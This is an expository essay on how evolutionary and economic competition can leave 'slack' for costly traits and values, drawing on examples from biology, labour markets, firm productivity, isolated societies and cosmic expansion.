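- Selection without adaptation, or the reverse: a mutation that doubles the number of eggs can spread even if food is so limited that the population ends up no larger. A coral can suit its surroundings because the current shapes it as it grows.
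- Several adequate solutions: land snails on windy Bahamian coasts have evolved thick, squat, white shells through 12 combinations of growth patterns, and there is usually no reason to think one is better than another.
- Later use: an organism finds a use for a part that exists for some other reason, as the mosaic artists did.

### Replies from Dennett and Mayr

The philosopher Daniel Dennett, in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), agrees that untested stories about adaptation deserve criticism, but he thinks the critics offer no alternative research programme. He recommends rules of thumb from the biologist George Williams, who advised against invoking adaptation when a trait follows from physics or a general requirement of development, or is a by-product of another adaptation. For example, gravity explains why maple leaves fall down, so there is no need to ask how this benefits the tree.

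In *One Fan's Pratfalls* (1996), Dennett adds that everybody accepts that some traits are not adaptations, and that the dispute is about how important those traits are. He also rejects the architectural example. The triangular surfaces in St Mark's, properly called pendentives, are probably the best of several ways to support a dome, so they are good design. This is a fair point about the building, but it doesn't affect the biological argument. Blood is red because of the molecule that carries oxygen, whether or not blushing later turned out to be useful.

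In *How to Carry Out the Adaptationist Program?* (1983), the biologist Ernst Mayr argued that researchers should attribute a trait to chance only after every adaptive explanation has failed, because they can show that selection would favour a trait but can almost never prove that it arose by chance. He saw nothing wrong with trying one adaptive explanation after another, as scientists in other fields do. William Harvey discovered the circulation of the blood partly by asking why veins have valves.

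Mayr's rule is good advice for finding functions but a poor way to estimate how many traits have none, because it classes a trait as non-adaptive only when researchers run out of possible functions to test. By-product explanations also need their own evidence. *Consciousness at sea* cites the philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd's argument that anyone proposing one has to show how development links the by-product to a trait that selection favoured.

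### Which kind of adaptationism matters for slack

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "adaptationism". *Three Kinds of Adaptationism* (Godfrey-Smith, 2001) distinguishes three logically independent views that the word covers. Empirical adaptationism holds that selection is so powerful and so little constrained that biologists can use it to largely predict how organisms evolve. Explanatory adaptationism holds that biology's central question is why organisms appear designed, and that selection is the answer. Methodological adaptationism is the view that researchers should begin by looking for good design.

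Only empirical adaptationism bears directly on slack. Selection could be the only explanation for eyes and wings, and the best place to start an investigation, yet have little influence on most other traits. Godfrey-Smith suspects that the biologist Richard Dawkins holds roughly this view. If selection explained only 1% of genetic change, Dawkins could reply that this 1% is what matters.

The biologist Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober proposed a test of empirical adaptationism. For each of many traits, researchers would compare a model that includes only selection with one that adds drift, genetic constraints and other influences. If the simpler model usually predicted about as well, empirical adaptationism would be right. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Adaptationism* reports that Orzack and Sober found only four studies in the literature with the necessary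 detail.

Even if most traits passed this test, there could still be slack. In *One Kind of Adaptationism*, Novick points out that such models compare a trait only with variants available to the population. A trait can therefore count as the best because competitors without it never arise.

### Five ways to keep a useless trait

The human chin has no known role in survival and is probably a by-product of other changes. *Low internal air space in plants with crassulacean acid metabolism* mentions the idea that it emerged as human teeth and jaw muscles shrank. A harmful by-product can persist as long as the benefit of the useful trait it comes with outweighs the harm. It becomes vulnerable when a rival gains the useful trait without the by-product.

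By-products can also become useful. Maple leaves turn yellow and orange in autumn because their remaining pigments show once the chlorophyll disappears. But Dennett notes that tourists pay to see New England's autumn colours, so people protect the brightest trees, and bright leaves now give a tree a small advantage. Biologists call a trait that has taken on a new function an exaptation. Feathers may be another example, if they kept animals warm before any animal used them to fly.

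Genetic correlation occurs when the same genes affect two traits. In mice, selection on body size alone also changes the brain, with a slope of 0.35 according to a calculation that Gould and Lewontin cite. At that slope, a doubling of body size would make the brain about 27% bigger. The same effect can preserve a costly trait. If *z*₁ is the costly trait and *z*₂ a useful one, the average of *z*₁ changes in each generation by

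$$\Delta \bar z_1 = G_{11}\beta_1 + G_{12}\beta_2$$

Here *G*₁₁ is the heritable variance of the costly trait, *G*₁₂ is its genetic covariance with the useful trait, and *β*₁ and *β*₂ are the selection gradients on the costly and useful traits. If *G*₁₁ is 0.5, *G*₁₂ is 0.2, and the gradients are −0.06 and 0.16, direct selection lowers the costly trait by 0.030 standard deviations per generation, while selection on the useful trait raises it by 0.032, so the costly trait hardly changes. This protection ends when the useful trait reaches its best value, or when new mutations remove the covariance between the two traits.

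Even the large human brain could have evolved without being directly selected for. In the model in *Why did the human brain size evolve?*, selection acts directly on the number of mature ovarian follicles, and the brain expands as a by-product. Overall, a larger brain usually increases fitness early in human evolution but slightly reduces it by the time of *Homo sapiens*.

Developmental constraint preserves parts that an embryo needs in order to form other parts. Mammal embryos form gill arches, although no mammal breathes through gills. Mayr explains that later stages of development depend on these arches, so keeping them is apparently easier than building a mammal without them. Such a constraint can last for hundreds of millions of years.

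A time lag usually preserves a harmful trait for less time than a constraint does. Hedgehogs curl up when threatened, which works against foxes but is fatal on a road. Cars have been common for only about a century, so selection has had little time to change the habit. Mayr writes that every shift to a new way of life leaves some features that are a hindrance. Humans, for example, walk upright with a body plan that evolved for four legs. That mismatch is millions of years old, so constraint probably explains it better than lag does.

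Finally, small populations accumulate excess DNA because each extra piece does too little harm for selection to remove it. Suppose an insertion lowers fitness by 0.0001%. This is 50 times below the threshold at which selection outweighs drift in humans, whose effective population size is 10,000. It is 800 times above the threshold in *E. coli*, whose effective population size is 400 million. This difference could help explain why almost 90% of *E. coli*'s DNA codes for proteins, compared with less than 2% of human DNA, though some of the rest regulates genes. Adaptationist biologists ask what any piece of DNA is for, whereas *Splendor and misery of adaptation* argues for starting from the hypothesis that it evolved neutrally.

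Together, a thousand of these insertions would lower fitness by about 0.1%, which is 20 times the threshold for effective selection in humans. They can still persist because nobody is born without all thousand at once. A firm can accumulate pointless forms and meetings in the same way, until it faces a new rival that starts without them.

### Human values as by-products or leftovers

On one reading, the values that people prize most survive as by-products of selected traits or as holdovers from earlier conditions. Enjoyment of music and painting may be a by-product of being good at noticing patterns, and curiosity about distant galaxies may come from the same source as curiosity about the next valley. Care for strangers could be a holdover. When people lived in small groups, most of those they met were relatives or people they would meet again, so indiscriminate kindness was usually advantageous.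 In a city, the same impulse leads people to help someone they will never see again.

The economists Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, explain why evolution would produce values that can misfire like this. They ask why people want food and sex instead of just wanting offspring, and answer that nobody has enough children to learn from experience which behavior produces more. Suppose one way of life produces two children with a probability of 2/3 and one child otherwise, while another has these odds reversed. A person who tries each once and then chooses will pick the worse one a third of the time. Someone born preferring the better one will always choose it and have about 7% more children on average.

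*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) describes values as substitutes for natural selection. An animal that dislikes bitter berries spits them out before the poison kills it. But people can satisfy a preference without producing the result that made it useful, as couples do when they use contraception to satisfy their desire for sex without having children. A value that evolved through competition can therefore be a disadvantage today.

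### The case that competition produced them

The AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025) takes the opposite view in a December talk, arguing that competition itself produces prosocial values because a group whose members cooperate can defeat individuals who fight each other. Affection helps people find allies, and anger and envy lead them to punish those who cheat or become too powerful. Play and curiosity make people explore. Societies then develop these drives into abstract values such as justice and duty, and teach them to each new generation.

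According to Millidge, this happens only when agents have roughly equal power, something to gain from each other, and the ability to communicate and remember who cheated. Cheating must also be possible, since many values exist to prevent it. And agents must be unable to work out the best move in every situation, so that they rely on rules such as "thou shalt not steal". Millidge thinks AI systems that could make these calculations might cooperate without having values in the ordinary sense.

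A commenter on the talk raises an objection close to that last condition, distinguishing caring about a friend for the friend's own sake from cooperating because it is useful. People don't drop a real friend the way they quickly drop a habit that has stopped being useful. Competition might therefore favour cooperation without favouring friendship. In humans it seems to have produced both, but this doesn't show that it would do so in other agents. In a reply, someone who appears to be Millidge grants that competition can produce good things but doesn't always do so.

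If Millidge is right about a value, holding it is the most competitive behaviour, so its survival is not evidence of slack. His argument is strongest for loyalty, fairness among equals and anger at cheats. It is much weaker for concern about animals or people in the distant future, who can neither return a favour nor retaliate. Another commenter points to how humans have treated other species, which fits the idea that kindness depends on roughly equal power. Sacrifices for animals are therefore better evidence of slack than loyalty to friends, unless compassion for animals also earns people trust.

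### Evidence that would separate the readings

Whether a value needs slack to survive depends on its current effect on fitness. A value that once raised fitness but now lowers it survives only because selection is slow or weak. A value that began as a by-product may have become useful, as the bright color of maple leaves may have, and would then need no slack. To measure a value's current effect, researchers would have to compare people or groups that differ in the value but are otherwise similar, and count benefits such as reputation and allies as well as harms. They would need tens of thousands of subjects to detect a small effect, as in studies of wild animals.

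Comparisons between species can show whether a trait evolved for a purpose. Mayr's example is fleas, whose bristles match the fur or feathers of their hosts. Unrelated fleas on the same kind of host have evolved similar bristles, which is hard to explain unless the bristles help. Millidge notes that cooperation has evolved independently many times and that many animals show something like affection and play. This supports his account of those drives but is little evidence about art or care for strangers.

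Useful traits may also vary less than useless ones. Gould and Lewontin describe the palaeontologist Adolf Seilacher's work on a zigzag pattern in shellfish. In many clams the pattern is hidden, because they live buried or have an opaque outer layer. It varies much less in one species that uses it as camouflage. By this test, large differences in how much people care about art would suggest that art isn't essential for competing. The test is less reliable for culture, since different customs may suit different places.

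Secret generosity fits all of these explanations, because people who follow a rule of thumb don't stop when no one is watching. Comparing places where people remember who helped them with places where they don't would be more informative. If care for strangers benefits people through their reputations, generous people should do better than others where reputations matter and worse where they don't. If it is a leftover from life in small groups, they should do worse in large modern societies even where reputations matter. If it is a by-product, it should vary with the trait it is attached to, whether or not people remember who helped them.

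## Dominant competitors and imperfect markets

A firm that faces little competition can spend money on things that don't help it compete. Under perfect competition, the price only just covers a firm's costs, including the return its investors could get elsewhere. A firm that pays for something its rivals do without makes a loss, and if it raises its price, its customers buy from somebody else. A firm with market power can charge more than its costs without losing all its customers. Its owners or managers can spend the difference on whatever they like, which may not be admirable.

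### Employers who pay to discriminate

In the economist Gary Becker's 1957 model, an employer with a "taste for discrimination" gives up profit to avoid hiring certain workers (Black 1999, *Investigating the link between competition and discrimination*). Becker measured this taste with a discrimination coefficient, *d*. If a worker from the disliked group earns a wage *w*, the employer acts as if it were *w*(1 + *d*).

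Suppose men and women are equally productive, but men earn $20 an hour and women $18. An employer whose *d* against women is 20% acts as if a woman's wage were $21.60, so he hires men. If his factory needs 100 people for 2,000 hours a year each, he pays $4 million in wages instead of $3.6 million. His other costs are $1.4 million, including a normal return of $500,000 on the $5 million he has invested.

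| | Revenue | Profit above the normal return, hiring women | Profit above the normal return, hiring only men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market power | $6 million | $1 million | $600,000 |
| Perfect competition | $5 million | 0 | −$400,000 |

With market power, the employer can keep hiring only men until his revenue falls by more than 10%. Under perfect competition, he earns $100,000 on his $5 million, or 2% instead of 10%. He could accept that if he owns the factory outright, but rivals who reinvest their 10% will outgrow him.

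He could also sell the factory and earn 10% elsewhere. *A Short Note on Discrimination and Favoritism in the Labor Market* (2016) extends Becker's model and concludes that markets drive out employers who discriminate against a group in the long run, but not those who favour one. This is plausible if an owner who enjoys employing his relatives would lose that pleasure by selling, while an owner who dislikes employing women would escape the problem.

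Competition can also remove the financial cost of prejudice. According to Chicago Booth's *How Gary Becker Saw the Scourge of Discrimination*, Becker expected black workers to move over time to the employers who discriminated least. If those employers have enough jobs for everyone the others reject, the wage gap closes. An employer who hires only white workers then pays no more in wages than his rivals, so his prejudice survives even without slack.

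### Did stronger competition reduce discrimination?

Becker predicted that strong competition would, over a long time, drive bigoted firms out of business. A commentary in IndustryWeek objects that discrimination still exists, but this does not by itself refute him, because competition may be weak or recent. Lang and Lehmann survey models in which workers have to search for jobs. A worker who would need weeks to find another employer may accept a low wage, so even a firm with many rivals has some power over its staff. Discrimination can also be profitable. If a restaurant's customers prefer white waiters, competition rewards the owner for hiring them.

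A better test is to compare an industry before and after competition increases. Sandra Black and Philip Strahan did this for American banks in *The Division of Spoils* (2001). States had long limited where banks could open branches, which protected local banks from rivals. After states lifted the limits, men's wages in banking fell by about 12% and women's by about 3%, and women's share of managerial jobs rose. In *Importing Equality?* (2004), Black and Elizabeth Brainerd found that growing imports narrowed the gender pay gap more in manufacturing industries where few firms had competed before.

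Both results fit Becker's prediction, but they don't prove that prejudice caused the gaps. Men may have been better at bargaining for a share of the banks' profits. Either way, the banks had been paying men more than necessary and largely stopped when competition increased.

### The claim that markets select profit-maximizers

Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that economists can assume firms maximize profits, because natural selection in markets favours those that do. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, had made the weaker claim that a firm survives if it makes a profit, whether or not it makes the largest profit possible. He compared this to a race, which the fastest runner wins "even if all the competitors loaf".

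Alchian also argued that selection works without anyone trying to maximize anything. In his example, thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads they pick at random, and only one road has petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road are still driving, and they look as if they had planned well.

For the same reason, a firm's long life is weak evidence of skill. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who won the first toss loses the lead. About a hundred pairs are still playing after ten years and, if their heirs take over, about a dozen after a thousand years.

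The economist Stephen Enke replied to Alchian in 1951 that, if firms compete actively, only those close to the maximum profit will survive in the long run. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) reviews later work that limits this claim. Selection can't favour profit-maximizers if no firm maximizes profit. When profits are uncertain, maximizing them can also endanger a firm. Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner showed in 1999 that a firm that maximizes the expected value of its dividends keeps only a limited reserve, so a long enough run of losses will bankrupt it. A firm that keeps more money in reserve is more likely to survive.

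Blume and Easley also showed that inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones. A firm's profits depend on prices, and prices change as some firms grow and others shrink, so the most profitable method today may not be the most profitable later.

These results show that selection doesn't always favour profit-maximizers, but they give little reason to expect an owner who gives money away to survive. Such an owner keeps less money in the firm than a profit-maximizer would, which is the opposite of what Dutta and Radner's survivors do.

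### How much inefficiency survives

Firms that make the same product differ greatly in efficiency. Syverson (2010), in *What Determines Productivity?*, compared plants within narrow American manufacturing industries, such as saw blades. He measured total factor productivity, a plant's output from a given amount of labour, capital and materials. In the average industry, the plant at the 90th percentile produced 1.92 times as much from the same inputs as the plant at the 10th. In China and India, the ratio was more than five to one.

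Syverson explains how such gaps can last. In his model, a firm pays to enter an industry and only then learns how productive it is. Firms below a productivity cutoff lose money and leave, and the rest stay. The best firms don't take over the market, because their costs rise as they expand or because some customers prefer other products. A firm's slack is how far its productivity exceeds the cutoff. If a plant at the 10th percentile can survive, a plant at the 90th, which is 1.92 times as productive, could waste 48% of its output (1 − 1/1.92) and still match it.

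That figure is only a rough guide. It is too high if the weakest plants are about to close. But economists usually measure output by revenue, which tends to understate differences in physical efficiency, because more efficient plants tend to charge lower prices. Rotemberg and White (2021), in *Plant-to-Table(s and Figures)*, also found substantially larger productivity differences in what plants originally reported to the Census Bureau than in the Bureau's cleaned data, which researchers commonly use. Syverson thinks the broad pattern is robust, because the differences between plants are so large.

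Productivity gaps within an industry last longer than an individual plant's lead. Syverson reports that plants typically keep 60–80% of their lead or lag from one year to the next. At 70%, a plant that is 20% ahead of the average would be only about 3% ahead after five years, although errors in the yearly data make leads seem to shrink faster than they do.

Productive plants are still more likely to survive in nearly every country and period that economists have studied. But Baily, Hulten and Campbell (1992) found that plants opening and closing contributed very little to an industry's productivity growth over five years, while productive plants taking market share from unproductive ones contributed much more. An inefficient firm may therefore stay open for a long time while it shrinks.

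Some of these differences come from management. Syverson describes a 2007 study in which Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen's team telephoned plant managers at more than 700 medium-sized firms in the United States, Britain, France and Germany. The interviewers asked open questions about 18 practices, such as how the firm promoted people, and scored the answers without telling the managers. When different interviewers called more than 60 of the firms again, their scores had a correlation of 0.73 with the first set. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of management scores was associated with 3.2–7.5% higher productivity, which is 10–23% of the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles of productivity.

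Firms that faced more competition were better managed. Firms were worse managed if the founder's family owned them and had passed control to the eldest son. Family ownership itself was associated with good management, so the problem was how these families chose their chief executives. These owners seem to be acting on a non-fitness value at the firm's expense, since they put a son in charge when somebody else would probably do the job better.

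Bloom and Van Reenen also tried to show that good management causes high productivity. They used competition and inheritance by eldest sons to predict each firm's management score, and found that firms with higher predicted scores were more productive. This method assumes that competition affects productivity only through management, which is doubtful because competition also forces weak firms to close.

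### Managers who chose a quiet life

The people who run a large company usually own little of it. If they run it badly, its share price falls, and an outsider can buy the company and replace them. In the 1980s, many American states passed laws that made such hostile takeovers harder. In *Enjoying the Quiet Life?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003) used these laws to study what managers do when they are less likely to be replaced in a takeover.

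Bertrand and Mullainathan studied laws, passed by 30 states between 1985 and 1991, that barred a hostile buyer for three to five years from merging with a company or selling its assets. Each law applied to companies incorporated in the state, wherever their factories were. They could therefore compare two factories in New York, one owned by a Delaware company and the other by a California company, before and after Delaware passed its law in 1988. A recession in New York would affect both factories, but the law protected only the Delaware company's managers. The data contained 224,188 yearly records of individual factories from 1976 to 1995.

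After a law passed, factory workers' wages rose by about 1% and office workers' by about 4%. The share of plants that companies closed or sold each year fell by about 2 percentage points, from an average of 9%. The share they built or bought also fell by about 2 points, from nearly 7%, and companies didn't grow overall. The average plant dropped by more than one percentile in its industry's productivity ranking, and its return on capital fell by 0.8 percentage points, from an average of 21%. The fall in returns nearly disappeared when Bertrand and Mullainathan allowed for different trends in large and small plants.

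These managers seem to have preferred avoiding trouble to building empires, which economists had often assumed managers want to do. Closing a plant means fighting a union, and opening one means a lot of work. Managers may also have paid higher wages to avoid conflict with their staff. The workers benefited, but their productivity didn't rise enough to cover the higher wages.

Later studies cast doubt on whether the laws gave managers much extra protection. Karpoff and Wittry (2015), in *Institutional and political economy considerations in natural experiments*, point out that about 90% of the companies covered by these laws had been under strict earlier laws until the Supreme Court effectively struck those down in 1982, so managers were well protected for much of the "before" period. They examined seven company-level outcomes, such as debt and return on assets, that the new laws had seemed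 to affect. Four of the effects lost statistical significance when they took account of other laws, court rulings and companies' own defences.

Baker (2023), in *State Antitakeover Provisions Don't Actually Do Much*, re-examined these outcomes with newer statistical methods and found little evidence that the laws had any consistent effect. By the late 1980s, many boards could already block a takeover with a "poison pill". The pill gives every shareholder except the hostile buyer new rights that dilute the buyer's stake, and a board can adopt one in a day.

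Neither study re-examined the plant records. Bertrand and Mullainathan also found similar effects using only data from 1987 to 1995, which leaves out the period of the earlier laws. But that doesn't answer the objection about poison pills. If the new laws barely changed managers' job security, something else probably caused the changes in wages and plant closures. The quiet life plausibly describes what managers do with slack, but this evidence for it is fragile.

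### Near-perfect competition is rare

Mowshowitz's *Perfect Competition* calls markets close to the ideal "notably rare exceptions". When he searched for an example, the top result was farmers' markets, which he had already chosen as his main example of highly imperfect competition. In *Moloch Hasn't Won*, he argues that most of Alexander's examples don't match the world. Few employers pay only the minimum wage, local governments often pass rules that businesses dislike, and most countries spend a moderate share of their income on their armies.

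Not all of these examples are evidence of slack. An employer may pay more than the minimum wage because it has to compete for workers. Local rules that businesses dislike are better evidence, because a town that passes them risks losing jobs and tax revenue to its neighbours.

Competition can also be harsher than the textbook ideal. *Perfect Competition* uses the term "super-perfect competition" for markets in which firms lose money but can't easily leave, and gives ride-hailing apps and, at times, airlines as examples. Too many firms enter such a market because they hope to dominate it later. Market power gives the eventual winner slack, but all the firms can use up their slack while competing for that power.

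Mowshowitz also thinks that a society with no surplus would eventually collapse. People would stop maintaining roads, defending shared rules and raising children, and the next shock would destroy it. But he accepts that shocks may stop in a static, technologically advanced future, and that many markets move towards perfect competition if nothing disturbs them. The rarity of perfect competition today is therefore weak evidence about the distant future.

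### How long a large lead lasts

A state or company that is far ahead of its rivals has slack even if they compete as hard as they can. If it is *L* times as large as its nearest rival and grows at a rate *g* while the rival grows at a faster rate *r*, the rival catches up after

$$T = \frac{\ln L}{\ln(1+r) - \ln(1+g)}$$

years. Suppose a state has ten times its rival's economy and spends so much on art and welfare that it grows by 2% a year instead of 3%. If the rival grows by 3%, it needs 236 years to catch up, or 71 if the lead was only twofold. In a fast-growing field, the same lead is worth much less. If an AI developer has ten times its rival's computing power, but adds 50% a year while the rival doubles, its lead lasts eight years.

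A dominant competitor's lead can also give slack to those it protects. Mowshowitz notes that the United States has long complained that its allies in Europe and Japan spend too little on defence. They could do this partly because the United States protected them, so their slack depended on American policy as well as on the size of the American lead.

Imitation can end a lead much sooner than the formula implies. A rival that copies the leader's methods doesn't have to repeat the research behind them, so it can grow much faster than the leader did. High profits also attract new competitors. In the factory example, a newcomer that hired women could cut prices by 12% and still make a profit, while the employer who hired only men would lose money if he matched those prices. He is safe only while a patent, a licence or the cost of a new factory keeps newcomers out.

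Even if no competitor appears, a takeover can stop him from acting on his preference. The factory would earn $400,000 a year more if it hired women, so a buyer who wants a 10% return could pay up to $4 million more than it is worth with an all-male staff. A sole owner can refuse the offer, but shareholders without his prejudice would probably accept. States face a similar danger from coups, in which a new group seizes the whole country's resources without first having to outgrow the country.

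Finally, people inside a dominant organization compete for its surplus. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's data, employment in head offices and similar offices rose by roughly 10% after the takeover laws, although the companies as a whole didn't grow. Whatever caused this, people close to the top gained more than factory workers did.

The same can happen in a state with no serious foreign rival, or even in a singleton (a single decision-maker with no outside rival). Suppose half of a large state's officials belong to factions that spend part of their budgets on the arts, while the others spend everything on winning supporters. If the art-loving factions have a 5% disadvantage in each four-year term, their share of the offices falls to about 22% within a century. The state could afford the art throughout, but fewer and fewer officials would want to pay for it.

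## Isolation and weak contact between competitors

A remote village can keep a disadvantageous custom for centuries if no stronger competitor ever reaches it. Selection acts only on competitors that meet or draw on the same resources, so seas, mountains and distance can create slack. How much they create depends on how many outsiders get through and on whether the custom is a disadvantage everywhere or only outside the village.

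### How much contact a local custom can withstand

Suppose harvests often fail in a mountain valley, so households that pool their grain do 5% better there than households that don't. On the plain below, nobody pools grain. In each generation, families from the plain take over 1% of the valley's farms. If *p* is the share of valley households that pool grain, selection raises it by about *sp*(1 − *p*) per generation, and migration lowers it by *mp*, where *m* is the newcomers' share of the farms. The two effects balance at

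$$\hat p \approx 1 - \frac{m}{s}$$

With *s* at 5% and *m* at 1%, the share is 80%. *A Survey on Migration-Selection Models in Population Genetics* (2013) gives a more exact formula for organisms with two copies of each gene, (1 − *m*/*s*)/(1 + *m*), which comes to 79%. If newcomers take 3% of the farms, the share falls to about 40%. At 5% or more, pooling dies out, even though it is the better custom for the valley. Biologists call this migration swamping.

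Migration swamps a trait more easily when the trait depends on many genes. Yeaman (2022) explains in *Evolution of polygenic traits under global vs local adaptation* that selection on the whole trait can be strong while selection on each gene is weaker than migration. If ten separate variants each contribute 0.5% to a 5% advantage, a migration rate of 1% can eliminate them one by one. Neighbouring variants on a chromosome are harder to eliminate because they act like one variant with a larger effect.

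Immigrants' genes also arrive together, which helps local variants survive while migration is low. The children and grandchildren of immigrants carry many unsuitable variants at once, so selection removes these variants as a group before they can spread separately. In a model in *Reproductive isolation via polygenic local adaptation in sub-divided populations*, local variants at many genes therefore became only slightly rarer as migration increased, until migration passed a threshold and they collapsed. If customs behave similarly, a community could absorb more and more newcomers with little visible change and then quickly lose its way of life.

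Migrants can also sustain a trait where it is a disadvantage, as a steady flow of converts can. Sticklebacks, small fish that live in both the sea and fresh water, may be an example. A very old genetic variant that reduces their bony armour is rare in the sea but has spread repeatedly in fresh water. *When should adaptation arise from a polygenic response* suggests that a balance between migration and selection could help explain this.

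### Traits that are a disadvantage everywhere

The valley's custom survives because it is an advantage there, so it isn't a non-fitness value. According to the mathematics in the 2013 survey, selection never preserves a rare trait that is a disadvantage everywhere, regardless of the number of places or how migrants move between them.

A value of this kind needs nearly complete isolation to survive. Suppose all 1,000 members of a population hold a value with a 5% disadvantage. By Kimura's formula, one newcomer without the value has a 9.5% chance of founding a line that replaces everyone else, so on average it takes about ten newcomers for one to succeed. That many arrive in about ten generations if one comes per generation, and in about a thousand if one comes every hundred generations. By contrast, if one newcomer came per generation, a custom with a 5% local advantage would still be held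 by 98% of the population.

A more competitive type can also arise inside the population. If one birth in a million produces it, a population of 1,000 has one such birth every 1,000 generations, and one that succeeds about every 10,000 generations. Isolation can therefore preserve a value in a small population for a long time, but not permanently.

### Island birds and renewed contact

Birds on islands without predators have repeatedly lost the ability to fly. Flight takes a lot of energy, so selection can favour flightless birds where flying brings no significant benefit (*Convergent morphological responses to loss of flight in rails*). According to *Rapid loss of flight in the Aldabra white-throated rail*, species in 26 bird families have lost flight, and more than a quarter of living species of rail, a family of mostly ground-dwelling birds, can't fly. Counts of living species understate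 how often birds have lost flight, because so many flightless species are extinct (*Emergent patterns of island biodiversity in the Anthropocene*).

Flightlessness was an advantage on these islands, so isolation did not preserve a disadvantageous trait there. It removed the pressure to keep flight as a defence, and the birds lost it. Biologists consider the loss of flight rapid and irreversible, so a flightless lineage can't regain flight when predators arrive.

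People eventually brought rats, pigs and other predators to most islands. Szabo, Khwaja and colleagues (2012) found in *Global Patterns and Drivers of Avian Extinctions* that 78.7% of the bird species that have died out since 1500 lived on oceanic islands. *Scientists’ warning* estimates that humans are 12 times as likely to drive an island species to extinction as a continental one. Some of that difference probably comes from the small ranges and populations of island species. But *Shared traits underlie prehistoric bird extinctions on continents and islands* found that flightlessness itself significantly influenced which island birds died out. Many island birds also failed to recognize predators, which *Comparative Anatomy Supports the Evolution of Nocturnality in the Extinct Hawaiian Ibis* lists among the causes of extinction after people arrived.

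On Guam, even birds that could fly were defenceless against the brown tree snake, because they had evolved without any snake that climbed trees and raided nests at night. The snake reached the island soon after the Second World War, probably in military cargo, and ten of the twelve native forest bird species disappeared within a few decades. The Guam rail, which can't fly, survived only because conservationists caught some of the last birds and bred them in captivity.

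Renewed contact doesn't always end in replacement. During the last ice age, meadow grasshoppers survived in separate warm refuges in southern Europe, including Spain and the Balkans. When the ice retreated, the Balkan form spread across the continent and met the Spanish form in the Pyrenees, where the two still share a narrow border. Laboratory crosses between them produce sterile males, which helps explain why neither form has absorbed the other. The two forms were also roughly equal competitors when they met, unlike the birds and the snake.

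### Two isolated societies

The Moriori settled the Chatham Islands, about 800 kilometres east of New Zealand, around 1500. They followed a law, attributed to an ancestor named Nunuku, that forbade killing, and they ended duels at the first sign of blood. In 1835, about 900 Māori with guns arrived from New Zealand on a European ship. A Moriori council decided to keep the law and offer to share the islands. The invaders killed some 300 people and enslaved the survivors. More died from disease and mistreatment, and the Moriori population fell from about 1,700 before the invasion to about 100 by the early 1860s. Their descendants still honour Nunuku's law.

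The ban on killing may well have helped the Moriori while they were alone, because a feud could have ruined such a small society. It became a fatal disadvantage only when armed rivals arrived, and by then the Moriori had no recent experience of war.

Japan's isolation was less complete and its losses were much smaller. From the 1630s, its rulers forbade most people to leave and limited European trade to the Dutch at Nagasaki. The country supported a hereditary warrior class through two centuries of almost unbroken peace. Four American warships arrived in 1853, and under the treaties that followed, Japan gave up control of its tariffs and did not fully regain it until 1911. It escaped conquest by copying its rivals. By 1876, the government had abolished the warriors' stipends and their right to carry swords in public.

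Unlike the Moriori, Japan had enough time, people and wealth to imitate its rivals. Doing so saved the country but not the way of life that isolation had protected. Few societies are now as isolated as these two were, and the economist Robin Hanson considers this lack of isolation a danger in itself.

### Galaxies that move out of reach

The expansion of space may eventually isolate competitors completely. Our galaxy belongs to the Local Group, about 55 galaxies held together by gravity, while the expansion carries other groups away at an accelerating rate. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that in about 150 billion years not even light will be able to cross from the Local Group to its nearest neighbouring group. Migration between groups will then be impossible. This assumes that the expansion keeps accelerating, as the standard cosmological model predicts.

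Until then, contact is possible but extremely slow. Ord estimates that about 20 billion galaxies are still within reach at the speed of light, fewer than 5% of those we can see, and that about three more slip out of reach every year. Reaching half of the 20 billion at that speed would take 30 billion years. But much less time would pass for the travellers. According to *The Long-Term Future of Space Travel*, somebody in a constantly accelerating rocket could nearly reach the most distant accessible galaxies in about 100 years of their own time.

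A civilization that spread this far would lose touch with most of its settlements. Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, treats the distance that light can still cover, about 16.6 billion light-years, as a budget. A ship that travels a distance *R* at a fraction *v* of the speed of light uses up *R*/*v* of the budget, and each message between the colony and home uses up another *R*. A colony can therefore send a message home only if

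$$R \le \frac{v \times 16.6 \text{ billion light-years}}{1+v}$$

Half of the civilization's final volume lies beyond this distance if it expands at 26% of the speed of light, and seven-eighths does if it expands at close to the speed of light. Nearer settlements can communicate for much longer. Settlements in the Milky Way and NGC 300, a galaxy six million light-years away, could exchange about 2,770 messages, counting both directions. Those messages could carry persuasive arguments or competitive methods, so ideas can spread even when nobody travels.

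Isolation shields a distant colony from outsiders, but it also prevents the founders from keeping the colony faithful to their values. Olson points out that expansion doesn't depend on shared values, as long as each new settlement has its own reason to settle the next galaxy. Settlements that lose interest stay where they are, so the frontier will tend to consist of descendants of those that wanted to continue.

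By Ord's figures, a civilization without rivals could spend ten million years thinking before it expanded and lose only about 0.2% of the galaxies within reach. If it had a rival, it could lose nearly all of them by waiting that long, because a rival that left earlier and travelled at the same speed would reach every distant galaxy first.

### Whether a settled galaxy is cheap to defend

If defence takes far fewer resources than attack, whoever settles a galaxy can use most of the galaxy's resources for other things and still keep it. Millidge's essay *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* tests the premise with an imaginary war between the Milky Way and Andromeda, which are about 2.5 million light-years apart. Each side controls the energy of its whole galaxy and has the best technology that known physics allows.

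The attacker could combine lasers from across its galaxy into one beam. Summarizing Millidge's argument, Rob Wiblin of the careers organization 80,000 Hours writes that such a beam could deliver about 10³⁵ watts, enough to blow the Earth apart in roughly a thousandth of a second. It would arrive without warning. But the attacker would aim using information 2.5 million years old, and the beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive. It could hit stars and planets, whose paths are predictable, but not habitats that keep changing course.

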